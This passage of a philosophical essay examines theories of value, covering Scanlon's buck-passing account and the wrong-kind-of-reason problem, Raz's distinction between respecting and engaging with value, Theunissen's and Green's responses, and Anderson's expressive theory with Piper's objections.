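Anyone who defines value in terms of reasons has to specify which reasons count. If a demon will torture you unless you admire him, you have a strong reason to admire him. An account on which every such reason counts implies that the demon is good. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reason" problem. Someone who defines value by reasons to promote faces it too, since a demon could demand that people make more of something worthless.

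Parfit suggested that only "object-given" reasons count, meaning reasons provided by properties of the thing we are responding to. Your reason to admire the demon is "state-given", because it comes from the benefits of being in a state of admiration. But a demon can demand that you admire him for making the threat, and making such threats is a property of the demon. Suikkanen describes two replies. We could ask whether you would still have reason to admire the demon if he did not react to your attitudes. Or we could say that the threat matters only because suffering does, so it gives you no basic reason to admire the demon for his own sake.

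Scanlon instead appeals to people's interests in things of a given kind. People want hammers for driving nails, so the reasons that bear on whether a hammer is good are those that come from that interest. If a demon threatens to torture anyone who doesn't buy his firm's hammers, we have a reason to buy them, but the threat doesn't make them any better at driving nails. At most, Scanlon says, they become good hammers for appeasing a demon. This approach also explains why "good pebble" makes no sense until someone mentions an interest, such as needing a counterweight of a certain size.

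The relevant interests can be disputed. If people have reason to go to the theatre for an entertaining evening, a good play will have qualities like wit and credible dialogue. An avant-garde director might reply that audiences have more reason to want a play that disturbs them. Heuer, in *Explaining Reasons* (2006), asked why the buck should stop at "likely to provide an entertaining evening" rather than pass further down to the wit and the complex characters. Scanlon answers that wit is a reason to see a play only when, and because, it makes for an entertaining evening. The promise of an entertaining evening does not depend in the same way on the idea of a good play.

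This answer works best for tools, roles and other things that people want for a recognised purpose. Scanlon says that whether it extends to other forms of goodness depends on how clearly we can specify the relevant reasons. He takes what is good for a person to be what she has reason to want for the sake of how her own life goes. But suppose a man believes that he ought to suffer for his sins. If he were right, he would have a reason to want his life to go badly, yet it would sound absurd to say that suffering was good for him. Scanlon replies that this reason would come from morality and not from what the man's life is like for him, but he admits that the distinction may be less clear than it is for hammers. It is harder still to say which interests would settle whether a canyon is valuable.

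In the published version of the paper, Scanlon applies the same idea to remarks such as "It is a good thing that it rained". He holds that they make sense only if the context makes clear what point of view the speaker has in mind. If he is right, Moore asked an unclear question when he asked whether a universe would be good without regard to any point of view. This is the closest Scanlon's theory of goodness comes to ruling out a version of the promoting view. But Scanlon uses "point of view" to mean a set of considerations that we treat as possible reasons, and it need not be anyone's in particular. A utilitarian can specify the set as everyone's happiness and then say which outcomes are best from that point of view. She would still have to show that we have most reason to bring those outcomes about, as utilitarians have always had to do.

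### Courage and loyalty

Scanlon presented this paper at a 2023 conference in tribute to Raz, who had died in 2022, and it is now the opening chapter of *Engaging Raz* (Oxford University Press, 2025). Raz believed that we have reason to do something only when doing it has some value. Scanlon takes him to have meant that particular values, such as Raz's example of loyalty, give us reasons. This appears to conflict with the buck-passing account, which holds that a thing's other properties, rather than its value, give us reasons.

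Scanlon begins his reply with courage, which he thinks consists largely in responding correctly to reasons for and against taking a risk. A woman who wades into a river to save a child, for example, acts because the child is drowning and she judges that she can stand against the current. The value of courage is not among her reasons, so the buck-passing explanation is correct here. But in other cases the value of courage is itself a reason. Other people have reason to admire her for her courage, someone who hung back out of cowardice has reason to be ashamed, and parents have reason to bring up their children to be brave.

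Loyalty differs from courage because a loyal act can itself respond to the value of loyalty. Both require judgement, but a loyal person weighs a distinctive kind of reason, one that depends on her tie to a particular friend or cause. So it makes sense to say that she kept a secret out of loyalty, whereas the woman in the river was not acting out of regard for courage.

This is a concession to Raz. Scanlon now says that a value we can analyse in terms of reasons may pass the buck in some cases and provide reasons itself in others. He makes a similar point about what is good for a person. If something is good for me, that is not an extra reason for me to want it, because calling it good for me only means that I have reasons of a certain kind to want it. But the fact that it is good for me can be a reason for a friend who wants to help me. Scanlon admits that this departs from the broad form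 of his original claim, that goodness of any sort never gives anyone a reason to act. He still denies that everything good shares a single abstract property that gives us reason to promote it.

The concession does little to support the promoting view. Of the reasons Scanlon now attributes to values themselves, only the parents' reason to raise brave children is clearly a reason to produce more of something. A reason of loyalty is a reason to stand by a particular friend, whether or not doing so increases the amount of loyalty in the world.

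Scanlon and Raz reach nearly the same conclusion about a person's own good from different arguments. Scanlon argues that counting my own well-being as a further reason would be counting the same reasons twice. Raz argued that well-being consists in success in worthwhile relationships and pursuits, and that these contribute to it only if a person engages in them for their own value and not to improve her life.

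Scanlon adds an exception for people who do not yet have such relationships. A woman with no friends may have good reason to meet people because friends would make her life better. Her reasons cannot be about a particular friend, since she does not have one yet. Once she makes a friend, Raz's condition applies, and if she stays loyal only because friendship is good for her, the friendship will not improve her life in the way she hoped.

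## What does Raz think value requires of people who do not pursue it?

A woman with no friends may have good reason to make some, but she does nothing wrong if she prefers her own company. She would do wrong if she sneered at other people's friendships or tried to break them up. In *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001), Raz explains the difference by distinguishing between engaging with value and respecting it. People engage with a valuable thing when they take part in it in the way suited to it, for example by reading a novel or being a friend. They respect it when they recognise its value and do not destroy it, whether or not they engage with it.

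Raz holds that it is wrong not to respect what is valuable. Reasons to engage with what is valuable make it intelligible for someone to read a novel or make a friend, but a person who ignores them does not usually act wrongly. Raz imagines an evening on which he has better reason to see the new Tarantino film than to do anything else. If he stays at home, he may be lazy, unwise or weak-willed, but he has done no wrong.

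Raz had argued in earlier work that there is only one kind of reason for action. A person is required to do something when the reasons for it defeat the reasons for every alternative. Otherwise, it is only one of several sensible choices. On that account, the reasons to see the film require him to go, just as the reasons against cruelty require him not to be cruel, so the account could not explain why only the cruelty would be wrong. Raz offered his account of respect as the beginning of an explanation, and thought it was probably the most important part of the book.

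### The manuscript in the desk

Raz thinks everyone has reason to respect what is valuable, including people who do not pursue it. Respecting a thing means acknowledging its value in how one thinks and speaks about it, and preserving it, or at least not destroying it. These are the first two stages of what Raz considers the right response to value. The third is engaging with the thing, which is for people whom it attracts.

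Suppose Walter, who dislikes music, inherits a desk and finds in it the only surviving manuscript of a piano sonata. A pianist he trusts tells him it is very good. Walter can admit that the sonata would bore him, but he has reason not to call it worthless, because he has good evidence that it isn't. He does not need to understand what is good about it. Raz made this point about other people's ways of life in an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall, *from normativity to responsibility etc* (2014). He said that we should respect whatever is valuable in them even when we understand its value very imperfectly. He added that "pure gold is rarely found in human affairs", and that valuable practices often contain prejudice or superstition, which nobody should be complacent about. So if the composer dedicated the sonata to a tyrant, Walter can respect the music and still deplore the dedication.

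Walter also has reason not to light the stove with the manuscript or leave it in a damp cellar. It is the only copy, so burning it would destroy the sonata. If every music shop sold the piece, he could throw his copy away without showing the music much disrespect. Respect probably does not require him to spend his savings on an archive, but it gives him reason to post the manuscript to a library.

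He has no duty to learn the piano, go to recitals or pay anyone to write more sonatas. If he wanted to engage with the piece, he would have to do so in a way that suits music, such as playing it or listening attentively, rather than hearing it through a wall while doing his accounts.

On the teleological account, Walter's reason to keep the sonata in existence is of the same kind as his reason to bring an equally good one into existence. A defender of the account can point out that commissioning a sonata costs more than posting one. To remove that difference, suppose a foundation will pay for a new sonata of the same quality if Walter signs a form. Throwing away the form takes him about as much effort as throwing the manuscript into the stove, and either way the world has one fewer sonata than it would have had. Most people would still think that burning the manuscript was worse. Raz's distinction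 explains why, but a defender of the teleological account could instead appeal to an independent constraint, since many people think that destroying something is in general worse than failing to create it.

Raz thinks that everyone owes respect to what is valuable, but that the point of value is for people to engage with it. The Creativity Post's *What's the Point of Preservation* quotes him as saying that objects might exist and have value when nobody could appreciate them, but "there is not much point to that". The article adds that someone who asked you not to eat a delicious meal, so as to preserve its value, would have misunderstood what kind of value it has. Likewise, locking Walter's manuscript in a vault that nobody could ever open would be a poor way to preserve it, because what counts as preserving a thing depends on how people can engage with it.

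Engagement can include making new things. According to a review of *Engaging Reason*, an earlier collection of Raz's essays, he thinks the goodness of novels gives people reasons to write them as well as to read and discuss them. Similarly, a composer who loves sonatas has a reason to write one, but people who do not care for composing can leave it to others without failing to respect the value of sonatas.

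### Preferring other things

Marshall asked Raz whether declining to engage with something itself suggests a lack of respect. Raz replied that he could not see how it would. A man with strong legs and weak arms may take up running rather than rowing without thinking that rowing is an inferior sport. Someone who gets anxious about making decisions alone may choose a job that relies on teamwork without thinking less of more solitary work, or of the people who enjoy it. Both can distinguish how good an option is from how well it suits them.

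Raz holds that values are universal, so if music is valuable, it is valuable everywhere, including in Walter's house. He reconciles this with people's attachments to particular things by allowing them to favour some valuable things over others as long as they respect the rest. Raz adds two reasons for learning about practices one does not intend to join. The knowledge helps people see the faults in their own practices, and it gives them a real chance to change their minds.

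Floyd (2016), in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, argues that this freedom creates a problem for Raz's political theory. Raz believed that governments have a duty to give everyone an adequate range of valuable options, which may mean spending a disproportionate amount on the arts, religions and customs of small groups. Floyd imagines someone who loves opera and does not want to support any other art. Raz's theory of reasons gives little ground for criticizing him, since opera is neither better nor worse than the other arts and he is not trying to harm them. But most people in any society will prefer something other than its minority arts. If they all vote reasonably, they are likely to give those arts less support than Raz thinks morality demands.

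Raz has a partial answer, because this duty comes partly from people's need for worthwhile options to choose among, not just from the value of the arts. Floyd notes that the state need not support a practice that has no devotees. So if Walter should pay taxes towards a concert hall, he owes this to the people who want to use it, and he may wrong them by ignoring them even though he would wrong nobody by ignoring music. This does not answer Floyd's question of why the opera lover's own goals should give way. Raz tried to answer it by arguing that moral reasons have greater force than other reasons, but Floyd does not think he succeeded.

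### The promotion of value thesis

In *The Force of Numbers* (2004), Raz argues against what he calls the promotion of value thesis: "The only thing we have reason to do is promote value." Like Pettit, he describes the view as a generalisation of utilitarianism that keeps its account of what reasons are for.

Raz himself linked reasons with value, but he thought the value could lie in the act as well as in its consequences. A person can have a reason to listen to a sonata because listening to it is worthwhile, not because of anything it will bring about. His argument against the thesis has three premises.

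One of Raz's premises is that a theory of practical rationality must include an account of reasons for action. He argues that the standard that justifies acts has to fit the reasons people have for them, so a defender of promoting value cannot treat it as only the standard of justification and let people act with all sorts of other reasons in mind. If Ruth visits Leo in hospital for perfectly good reasons, her visit should not turn out to be unjustified, and whether it was justified should not depend on chance. Edith could avoid part of this objection by judging acts by their expected results, as she does in deciding whether to fight, because an unlucky outcome would then not count against a sensible choice. She would still have to explain how acts that people have sufficient reason to do could fail her test.

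The next premise is that people should act for the better reason, but that this doesn't mean maximising anything. In his book, Raz imagines choosing between a good performance of Janáček's opera *Jenůfa*, a new book by the philosopher G. A. Cohen and a dance party. One of them may be the best choice, but he doesn't think it makes sense to ask which would produce the most value, because that assumes they all produce amounts of the same thing.

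There may also be no best choice. Raz thought that many options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the opera and the book seem evenly matched, and then the opera house offers a free glass of wine. If the two options had been exactly equal, the wine would make the opera better. Many people would remain just as undecided, which suggests that the options were not equal. Numbers cannot represent the values of such options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

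A defender of promotion could say that people remain undecided because they do not know the exact values. She could also accept that options are sometimes incommensurable and ask only that people never choose an option worse than another. The second reply gives up the idea that there is always a greatest total to aim at, but keeps the idea that the point of acting is to produce value.

Raz also doubts that reasons always add up. He considers laws against murder and promises not to commit it. Someone who has promised not to murder does not seem to have a stronger reason to refrain than anyone else, although the promise appears to be one more reason. Some philosophers explain this by saying the reason against murder is already as strong as a reason can be. Raz points out that without further assumptions, this would make the reason not to kill one person as strong as the reasons not to kill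 a million. Those assumptions may be true, but he thinks they are unlikely to help the promotion of value thesis.

Raz does accept maximising in some cases. People can sensibly try to have as much money or as many educational opportunities as possible, because these are means to other goods or conditions for them. He also finds it hard to avoid thinking that numbers count when several people are involved. If we can give the same benefit either to one person or to each of two, we should give it to the two. He says nothing more about such cases in the book, but they matter most to many consequentialists. Edith wants to fight one war to prevent two because of what wars do to large numbers of people, and the example of the opera and the book gives her no reason to change her mind.

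Raz's last premise is that every version of the promotion of value thesis conflicts with reasons that we know we have, such as reasons of friendship. Ruth may visit Leo because he is her friend, without aiming to keep the friendship going, and she would have a reason to visit even if the friendship was certain to survive without it. Hurka would answer that she is promoting Leo's happiness. That answer does not help with a pianist who plays the sonata alone one evening because it is beautiful. A defender of the thesis could say that she promotes the state of affairs in which she plays it. But if playing the piece counts as promoting the playing of it, then everyone who does anything worthwhile is promoting value, and the thesis rules out little that Raz believes. It would still rule out Harold's reason not to fight, if his fighting would leave more peace in the world.

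### Why we owe people respect

Raz denies that we should respect other people's lives because life is good for them. He argues that staying alive is a precondition of anything good or bad happening to a person, and is not in itself good for them. Whether someone benefits from living longer depends on what the extra life contains. In the chapter *Respecting people*, Raz (2001) infers that the benefit of survival cannot ground our duty. Suppose one of Walter's neighbours is happily married and successful, while another is lonely and often ill. The first may get more out of the coming year than the second, but Walter has the same duty not to kill either of them. Raz allows that the duty might depend to some extent on the value of the person, since we may not owe murderers the same respect as others. But it does not vary with how well someone's life is going, and we respect the person rather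 than the life.

Raz holds instead that people are valuable in themselves because they are valuers, beings who can recognise and respond to value. They do not need to be useful to anything else to matter. The Stanford Humanities Center's *The Problem of Value Pluralism in Aesthetic Politics* quotes his remark that being a valuer has a point only because valuers can appreciate and respect values. This fits his view that valuable things, such as the sonata, have little point if nobody can appreciate them.

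Raz's argument about how value depends on other value supports this conclusion. Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, reconstructs it and attributes a similar argument to David Velleman. A thing's usefulness for a purpose gives us a reason only if the purpose is worth serving. For example, the fact that misinformation would help white nationalists is no reason to spread it. The argument extends this point to things that are good for people in their own right. Music enriches a listener's life, but that would not matter if the listener did not matter. If people mattered only because they were good for something else, we could ask whether that thing mattered, and so on without end. The chain has to stop somewhere, and Raz and Velleman think it stops with people, whose value does not depend on being good for anything.

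On this view Walter can treat his neighbours much as he treats the sonata. He has no duty to befriend them, because friendship is a way of engaging with a person, but he must not treat them as worthless. The general duty is the same everywhere, but Raz thinks social practices determine what it specifically requires. People might show respect for the dead by burial in one place and by cremation in another. Kalderon (2006), in *Respecting Value*, notes that Raz described his views as Kantian in origin, though Raz explains respect by the value of people rather than trying to derive it from reason alone.

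### Value as being good for someone

Nandi Theunissen agrees with Raz that people are valuable because of their relation to values, but she denies that they have a special kind of value that does not depend on being good for anyone. She thinks that everything valuable, including a human being, is valuable because it benefits or could benefit someone, and that people are valuable because they can be good for themselves.

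Theunissen's dissertation, *The Value of Humanity*, explains this through the idea of a final end, something a person pursues for its own sake over time. For example, a woman might have appreciating vintage motorcycles as a final end. She believes it is worthwhile, plans her holidays around the annual show, keeps treating it as a reason when deciding how to spend her time, and cares whether the restoration of the family motorcycle succeeds. Theunissen argues that each of these is part of a good life, and that a good life is valuable because it is good for the person who lives it. The capacity to have final ends therefore makes people valuable by enabling them to live lives that are good for them.

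This gives her a different way to stop the regress. A listener's value can consist in being good for someone, as long as that someone is the listener. By 2023 she thought she had conceded too much to Raz and Velleman, and she no longer believed we could learn that people are valuable just from the way the value of other things depends on them.

Donald Regan objected to theories like Theunissen's by asking why Cain should care about something that is good only for Abel. Raz answers that things are good for people because they are good. If a friend would benefit from a novel because it is excellent, its excellence also makes it good for other readers. Theunissen reverses the explanation. The novel is excellent because it is, for instance, inventive in form and perceptive about envy, but these features make it valuable only because they can benefit readers. She then separates the question of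 why something is valuable from that of who has reason to respond to it. Abel's capacity to live a life that is good for him explains why he is valuable, but since he is valuable, Cain also has reason to treat him accordingly.

That reply works only if being good for Abel amounts to being valuable in a sense that concerns Cain, and Regan doubts that it does. Raz avoids the difficulty by starting with a value that does not belong to anyone in particular. But he has to accept that people have a kind of value that does not consist in benefiting anyone. Theunissen finds it hard to understand how anything could be good without being able to change something for the better.

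The two theories also differ over who counts. Raz's valuers include someone who goes to the opera only once but listens with understanding. Theunissen doubts that a capacity for such scattered responses is enough, because she thinks a good life needs longer-term aims, but she invites readers who find this too strict to substitute a weaker condition. She sets aside people in irreversible comas and people with profound disabilities, who may lack the capacity for final ends or be unable to exercise it. Raz faces a similar problem if such people cannot value anything, which he cannot solve by appealing to a value that does not depend on benefit.

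Raz and Theunissen differ less about how to treat people. Theunissen holds that we should respect others by not impeding their capacity to have ends, and should also promote the ends they have. She points out that Raz explains our reasons to respect people by the fact that they are valuers, and that this explanation does not depend on the claim that their value is independent of benefit. So a philosopher can hold that all value consists in benefiting someone and still think that value calls for respect as well as promotion.

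### Green's criticism and Raz's reply

On Raz's account, Walter has the same general kind of reason to respect his neighbours as to respect the manuscript. It can seem demeaning to group people with a manuscript. Unlike the manuscript, a neighbour Walter lies to can complain, demand an apology or forgive him.

Leslie Green, a philosopher of law, examined Raz's account of respect in *Two Worries about Respect for Persons* (2010). In a reply published with it, *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) took Green to be criticising one of the most basic parts of his view, that values give us reasons both to engage with them and to respect them. Raz restated the requirement of respect as a requirement to respect what has value "for the value it has". People have a different value from manuscripts, so the fitting treatment differs. Walter can respect a manuscript by keeping it dry, but respecting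 a neighbour involves things like listening to her objections.

In his reply, Raz also insisted that the value of persons is only one of several reasons to respect people, and that all of these reasons come from the value of whatever we are respecting. For example, Walter might respect a neighbour both as a person and for her skill as a surgeon. Raz wanted to remove what he called the "halo" that sometimes surrounds duties of respect for persons. He accepted that we have such duties, but denied that reasons of respect always trump other reasons.

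This makes respect easier to combine with people's other reasons for action. If Walter is trapped by snow with a freezing child, and the manuscript is the only thing that will start a fire, he should burn it, and he can do so while fully recognising the sonata's value. Raz's earlier statement that it is wrong not to respect what is valuable must therefore allow that other reasons are sometimes stronger. His reply explains less well why a neighbour can demand respect or forgive a lack of it, since many valuable things can do neither.

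It also leaves open whether Walter may burn his sonata to save five others, a trade much like the one the two curators disagreed about. If reasons of respect can be outweighed, the reasons to save the five might together outweigh the reason not to burn the one. To condemn the exchange, Raz would need to add that the reason not to destroy a valuable thing is not outweighed by the reasons to save five like it.

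## How does Anderson tie rational action to expressing attitudes?

Whereas Scanlon and Raz ask what reasons valuable things give us, Elizabeth Anderson begins with people's attitudes towards those things. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that something is good if it is rational to value it, and that an act is rational if it adequately expresses rational attitudes towards people and things. She calls these views the rational attitude theory of value and the expressive theory of rational action.

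Much of the book is about the limits of economic reasoning. Anderson rejects cost-benefit analysis, which compares policies by putting a price on everything at stake, including human safety and the natural environment. She thinks people rightly value such things in several ways, which a single scale of prices cannot represent.

### Ways of valuing

People rarely experience things as simply good. They find a dessert delectable, a joke hilarious or a revolution liberating. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that science has found no values in the world and no moral sense that detects them. Anderson replies that there is nothing mysterious about finding a joke hilarious. But not every good thing is an object of experience. No particular feeling comes with knowing a country's literacy rate, or knowing that an endangered species' habitat is stable. These things can be good because people can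 care about them.

To value or care about something is to have a set of attitudes that affect what one notices, feels, wants and does. Parents who love their children are alert to their needs, are alarmed when they get hurt, and take their welfare seriously when making decisions. Adrian Piper (1996) adds in *Making Sense of Value* that parents who felt proud of their children's achievements but indifferent when they were in danger would not properly count as valuing their children at all.

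Valuing something is different from judging that it is valuable. A woman may laugh at a racist joke and then be embarrassed because she judges that it did not deserve her laughter. She may also judge a joke funny but be too depressed to laugh. Anderson concludes that to judge something good is to judge that it is "properly valued", a phrase Scanlon also used about friendship five years later. By "properly" she means "rationally". In her view, an attitude is rational if people who exchanged reasons in search of a common point of view would endorse it. Like Scanlon, she has to explain why a demon's threats are the wrong kind of reason to admire him.

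Anderson's theory develops an idea from Franz Brentano, who held that a thing is good if and only if it is correct to love it. She adds that there are several kinds of love, as well as other ways of valuing, including respect, admiration, appreciation and use. At a concert, for example, a woman might love the brother who came with her, respect the stranger in the next seat, admire the pianist's skill, appreciate the sonata and use the handrail on the way out. To merely use something is to subordinate it to one's own purposes, which is a sensible way to treat a handrail but not a brother.

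Only some of these attitudes depend on merit. People do not admire musicians who lack skill and dedication, but parents can love an infant whatever her qualities. They may rave that little Melissa has her father's eyes, but that is not why they love her. So a thing can be good, in the sense that it is rational to value it, without meeting any prior standard. Scanlon's account can cover this case too, but only if some property of the infant, such as being their daughter, gives her parents their reasons for loving her.

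Anderson explains people's different priorities by their ideals, or conceptions of the kind of person they ought to be. Someone whose ideal is to be a connoisseur of fine art will train herself to notice subtle qualities in paintings and be appalled when great works are damaged. A union activist will try to build solidarity with other workers. Nobody could live up to every worthwhile ideal, so it does not make sense for everyone to take the same attitudes to the same things. Like Raz, Anderson can therefore say that Walter can admit that the sonata is good without caring for music.

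Anderson also distinguishes goods that people may stop caring about from goods whose neglect would reflect badly on them. Someone who no longer wants physical comfort might seem quirky, but someone who no longer wants to stand up for her beliefs would fall short of her own ideal of integrity and think less of herself.

### How acts express attitudes

Attitudes guide action by affecting what people count as a reason. Anderson and Pildes (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, explain this with an example adapted from Korsgaard. Suppose a man's mother is in hospital. If he has a contagious illness, he has a good reason to stay away. If he stays away only because visiting would be unpleasant, he is being callous. His mistake is to treat avoiding unpleasantness as a sufficient reason not to visit his mother. Staying away is not always wrong, as the case of illness shows, and wanting to avoid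 unpleasantness is a perfectly good reason to turn off the television.

On the expressive theory, we therefore assess the connection between an act and its goal. To decide whether it is rational to act for the sake of a goal, we ask whether someone with rational attitudes towards the people involved would accept that goal as a reason for the act. In the moral version of the theory, we ask the same question about someone with morally required attitudes.

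Anderson and Pildes distinguish expressing an attitude from communicating it, so an expressive action need not be meant for an audience, as sending flowers is. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, though she hopes nobody will notice. Similarly, a father who helps his daughter for her own sake expresses his love even if she never finds out. If he never treats her interests as reasons to help her, he does not love her, even if he says he does.

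People do not have full control over what their acts express. Teenagers who sound a car horn late at night may intend only to call a friend, but they express a lack of consideration for the neighbours. A visitor from another culture who does not know the custom of shaking hands may express disrespect by failing to do so. Anderson and Pildes judge what these acts express by a public standard, so a person's sincere account of what he meant does not settle it.

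In her 1993 book Anderson made the connection with social norms even closer. In a passage that Piper quotes, she writes that each way of valuing depends on "a social setting that upholds norms for that mode of valuation". In her example, people honour someone by applauding her, deferring to her or offering her some other recognised tribute. If no one recognised any act as a tribute, it would be hard to say what honouring a person could consist in.

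### The ugly bracelet

In *The Extrinsic Value of States of Affairs*, a section of the second chapter, Anderson argues that not all rational attitudes are directed at states of affairs. If they were, her account of action would fit the teleological account of value. A loving parent would be someone who strongly desired that her child be happy, and expressing that desire would mean bringing about the child's happiness.

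Anderson uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in her own way. To value something intrinsically is to value it in itself, apart from valuing anything else. To value it extrinsically is to value it because one values something else, which need not be a goal it helps to achieve. Her example is an ugly, useless gift that someone treasures because a person she loves gave it to her. The gift's value depends on the value of the giver.

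In a later passage that Piper cites, the gift is a bracelet and the two friends become enemies. It would then make sense for the owner to stop cherishing the bracelet, even though it has not changed, because her reason for treasuring it is gone.

Anderson holds that most states of affairs are like the bracelet. It makes sense to want Ann to be happy because it makes sense to care about Ann. Piper quotes her as saying that states of affairs get their value from "the people, animals, and things it makes sense to care directly about". If Ann were not worth caring about, her happiness would give nobody a reason to do anything. The comparison is not exact, since a quarrel with Ann would be a poor reason to stop caring whether she was happy. But this is because Ann is still worth caring about after the quarrel, not because her happiness matters independently of her.

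On Anderson's account, Ann is valuable because it makes sense to love or respect her, and facts about her, such as that she is happy, matter because she matters. The teleological account instead explains Ann's value by the value of such facts. If Anderson is right, we have a reason to make Ann happy, but not obviously a reason to replace her with someone happier.

Anderson says this only of most states of affairs, and pleasure is a hard case for her. A hedonist will say that a moment of pleasure is good whoever has it, and that people matter because they can have such moments. To answer the hedonist, Anderson has to claim that concern for whoever feels the pleasure is more basic than concern for the pleasure itself. Many people would accept this about a friend but might doubt it about a mouse.

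### Can a person be an end?

Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint*, defends Moore's view that only states of affairs have intrinsic value. He quotes Anderson's claim that persons are "the immediate objects of our respect, benevolence, and love", just as paintings are the objects of admiring contemplation and pets the objects of affection. He takes her to mean that people and paintings are valuable as ends. But he argues that an end is a goal, and that goals are things we can bring about. Lucy herself therefore cannot be my goal, though listening to her or learning from her can.

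This is true of goals, but it does not undermine Anderson's position. She says we value people in themselves, which does not require making them our goals. I respect Lucy, and my respect affects which goals I adopt and how I pursue them. Tucker himself notes that when Kant called persons ends, he may have meant only that their value limits how others may use them.

Tucker's other objection is about double counting. Suppose Charlie is valuable because he is kind and diligent. We could say that Charlie is valuable, or that it is valuable that Charlie is kind and diligent. If we say both, we count the same value twice. Tucker prefers to attribute the value to the state of affairs, because that state already includes the features that make Charlie valuable.

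Anderson can agree that we should not add the two values together. On her view, the value of the state depends on the value of Charlie, much as the value of the bracelet depends on the friend who gave it, so there is no independent value to add. Double counting is also a mistake only if we are adding values up, as we do when we want to know how much value an act will produce, and someone who respects Charlie is not doing that. Tucker's example also assumes that Charlie is valuable because of his good qualities. Those qualities may explain why people admire him, but Melissa's parents do not love her for her kindness or diligence.

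In *A Distinction in Value*, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with Anderson that states of affairs get any value they have from the things involved in them. They think attempts to reduce the value of things to the value of states rest largely on the mistaken belief that preferring and promoting are the only fitting responses to value. Tucker accepts that if people and objects do have value of their own, that value may call for love, respect or care.

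Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, suggests that followers of Moore, who attribute intrinsic value to states such as pleasure, and followers of Kant, who attribute it to people, are using two different concepts. If so, Anderson does not contradict Moore merely by saying that Ann is intrinsically valuable. They would still disagree about action, because Moore derives what we ought to do from the value of states of affairs, while Anderson thinks this value must be explained by what it makes sense to care about.

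### The case against consequentialism

If Anderson is right about why states of affairs are good, then judging acts only by their results leaves out part of what matters. Suppose a doctor wants her patients to recover because she cares about them. Her concern gives her a reason to treat them, but also a reason not to trick them into treatment, even if trickery would help them recover. If we look only at how many patients recover, we ignore the concern that made her want them to recover.

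Consequences still matter on this view. Anderson and Pildes call it absurd to deny this, since someone who ignored what her acts did to people would not be caring about them properly. They say that, on expressive theories, we should pursue results that are good for people, provided that we do so by means compatible with caring about people in the right ways. The consequences that matter, on these theories, are those that would concern someone who rationally cared about the people affected.

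Anderson and Pildes also reject the suggestion, which a consequentialist might make, that expressing good attitudes is one more goal and that we should try to increase such expression in the world. They compare the expressive principle to the rules of grammar, which tell people how to speak, not to produce as many grammatical sentences as possible. A kind person aims at other people's good, not at being kind. Similarly, Ruth can express her loyalty to Leo by keeping his secrets without trying to increase the amount of loyalty in the world.

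The comparison with grammar shows that a standard for conduct need not be a goal, but it does not show that the standards for treating people are like this. Most speakers would happily utter one ungrammatical sentence to stop five others. Harold thinks he should not fight one war to prevent two, and the grammar example does not explain why he is right.

Anderson has two further objections to maximising, both in passages that Piper quotes. First, she argues that if goods are incommensurable, it makes no sense to maximise their values, which is similar to Raz's argument about the opera and the book. Second, she holds that what it makes sense to do now depends on what one has done in the past, as with Nina's promise to burn her neighbour's diaries. Defenders of the teleological account can accommodate some of this. Hurka, for instance, lets Ruth's shared history with Leo increase the value of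 his happiness from her point of view.

Edith could also accept the expressive theory. She might say that the rational attitude towards people is impartial benevolence, and that she enlists because she cares equally about everyone who might die in the three wars. She could add that a benevolent person will accept any sufficiently large benefit to people as a reason for whatever act produces it. Anderson and Pildes allow for this kind of disagreement, since they treat Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics as different views about which attitudes we should have.

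To answer Edith, Anderson has to show that people warrant respect as well as benevolence, and that a respectful person would not accept every gain in welfare as a reason to harm someone. Anderson argues more generally that we need many attitudes because relying on one would impoverish our responses to the world. This is persuasive about emotional life, but Edith could love her brother, admire pianists and appreciate sonatas, and still follow benevolence when her attitudes conflict.

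The theory has the same limitation when applied to whether Walter may burn his manuscript to save five other manuscripts. A connoisseur would be appalled at having to burn it, but she might do it to save the five, and this would not obviously express too little admiration for music. The expressive theory is more convincing about people. It is hard to imagine someone telling Leo that she respected him but had ruined his life to help strangers become friends.

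### Piper's defence of awkward people

In 1996 Nicholas Sturgeon and Piper criticised the book in *Ethics*, and Anderson replied to both in *Reasons, Attitudes, and Values* (1996). Piper accepted much of the book, including its criticisms of consequentialism, and focused on the link between having an attitude and expressing it in ways that other people recognise.

Piper thinks that people who really value something are disposed to act accordingly, but she denies that they must do so successfully or in a socially approved way. She jokes that Anderson's analysis "disses dorks, geeks, nerds, and dweebs". She describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to an expensive restaurant and gives her a small jewel box. The woman opens it expecting a ring and finds a ceramic pin with a clown's face. He may have meant that he was a clown giving himself to her, or that they should both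 keep their sense of humour. He clearly wants to show how much she means to him but does not know how.

Piper's best objection starts from one of Anderson's own claims. Anderson allows that a society may lack the norms its members need to express attitudes they endorse on reflection, and says that it is then rational to invent new norms. But people could find the existing norms inadequate for expressing their attitudes only if they already had those attitudes. So Piper concludes that conforming to shared norms cannot be a necessary condition of valuing something. If it were, it would also be hard to explain how anyone invented a new way of expressing affection or respect.

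The version of the theory in *Expressive Theories of Law* is less open to this objection. Anderson and Pildes describe attitudes as potentialities that need expression to be fully realised, which suggests that an attitude can exist incompletely before anyone has found a good way to express it. They also mention a bumbling lover who expresses his love so awkwardly that he repels the person he loves. He does love her but fails in how he shows it, and the man with the clown pin could be described in the same way.

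In the later version, a norm of expression also becomes mainly a rule about what to count as a reason, such as the rule that parents should treat their children's needs as reasons to look after them. A clumsy parent from any culture can follow that rule. Conventions like handshakes still matter, but they are a smaller part of the theory than the example of honour suggested. Piper seems to have remained unconvinced, since she repeated her objection almost word for word in a later book chapter, *The Problem of Moral Justification*.

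### Can an outsider's values be rational?

Piper's other objection concerns what makes an attitude rational. As Piper reads her, Anderson uses "makes sense" in two ways. Sometimes an attitude makes sense if we can explain it so that other people understand it. At other times it makes sense only if there are good enough reasons to have it. For example, I can understand why a frightened man hates strangers without thinking he should.

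An attitude passes Anderson's official test, which is the more demanding one, if people would endorse it after a discussion in which they followed certain rules. They must admit that their present attitudes may not be rational, give one another equal authority to criticise and make proposals, exclude nobody who is competent to take part, apply reasons consistently, and aim at agreement. They must also have some way to introduce new kinds of reasons and to criticise old ones.

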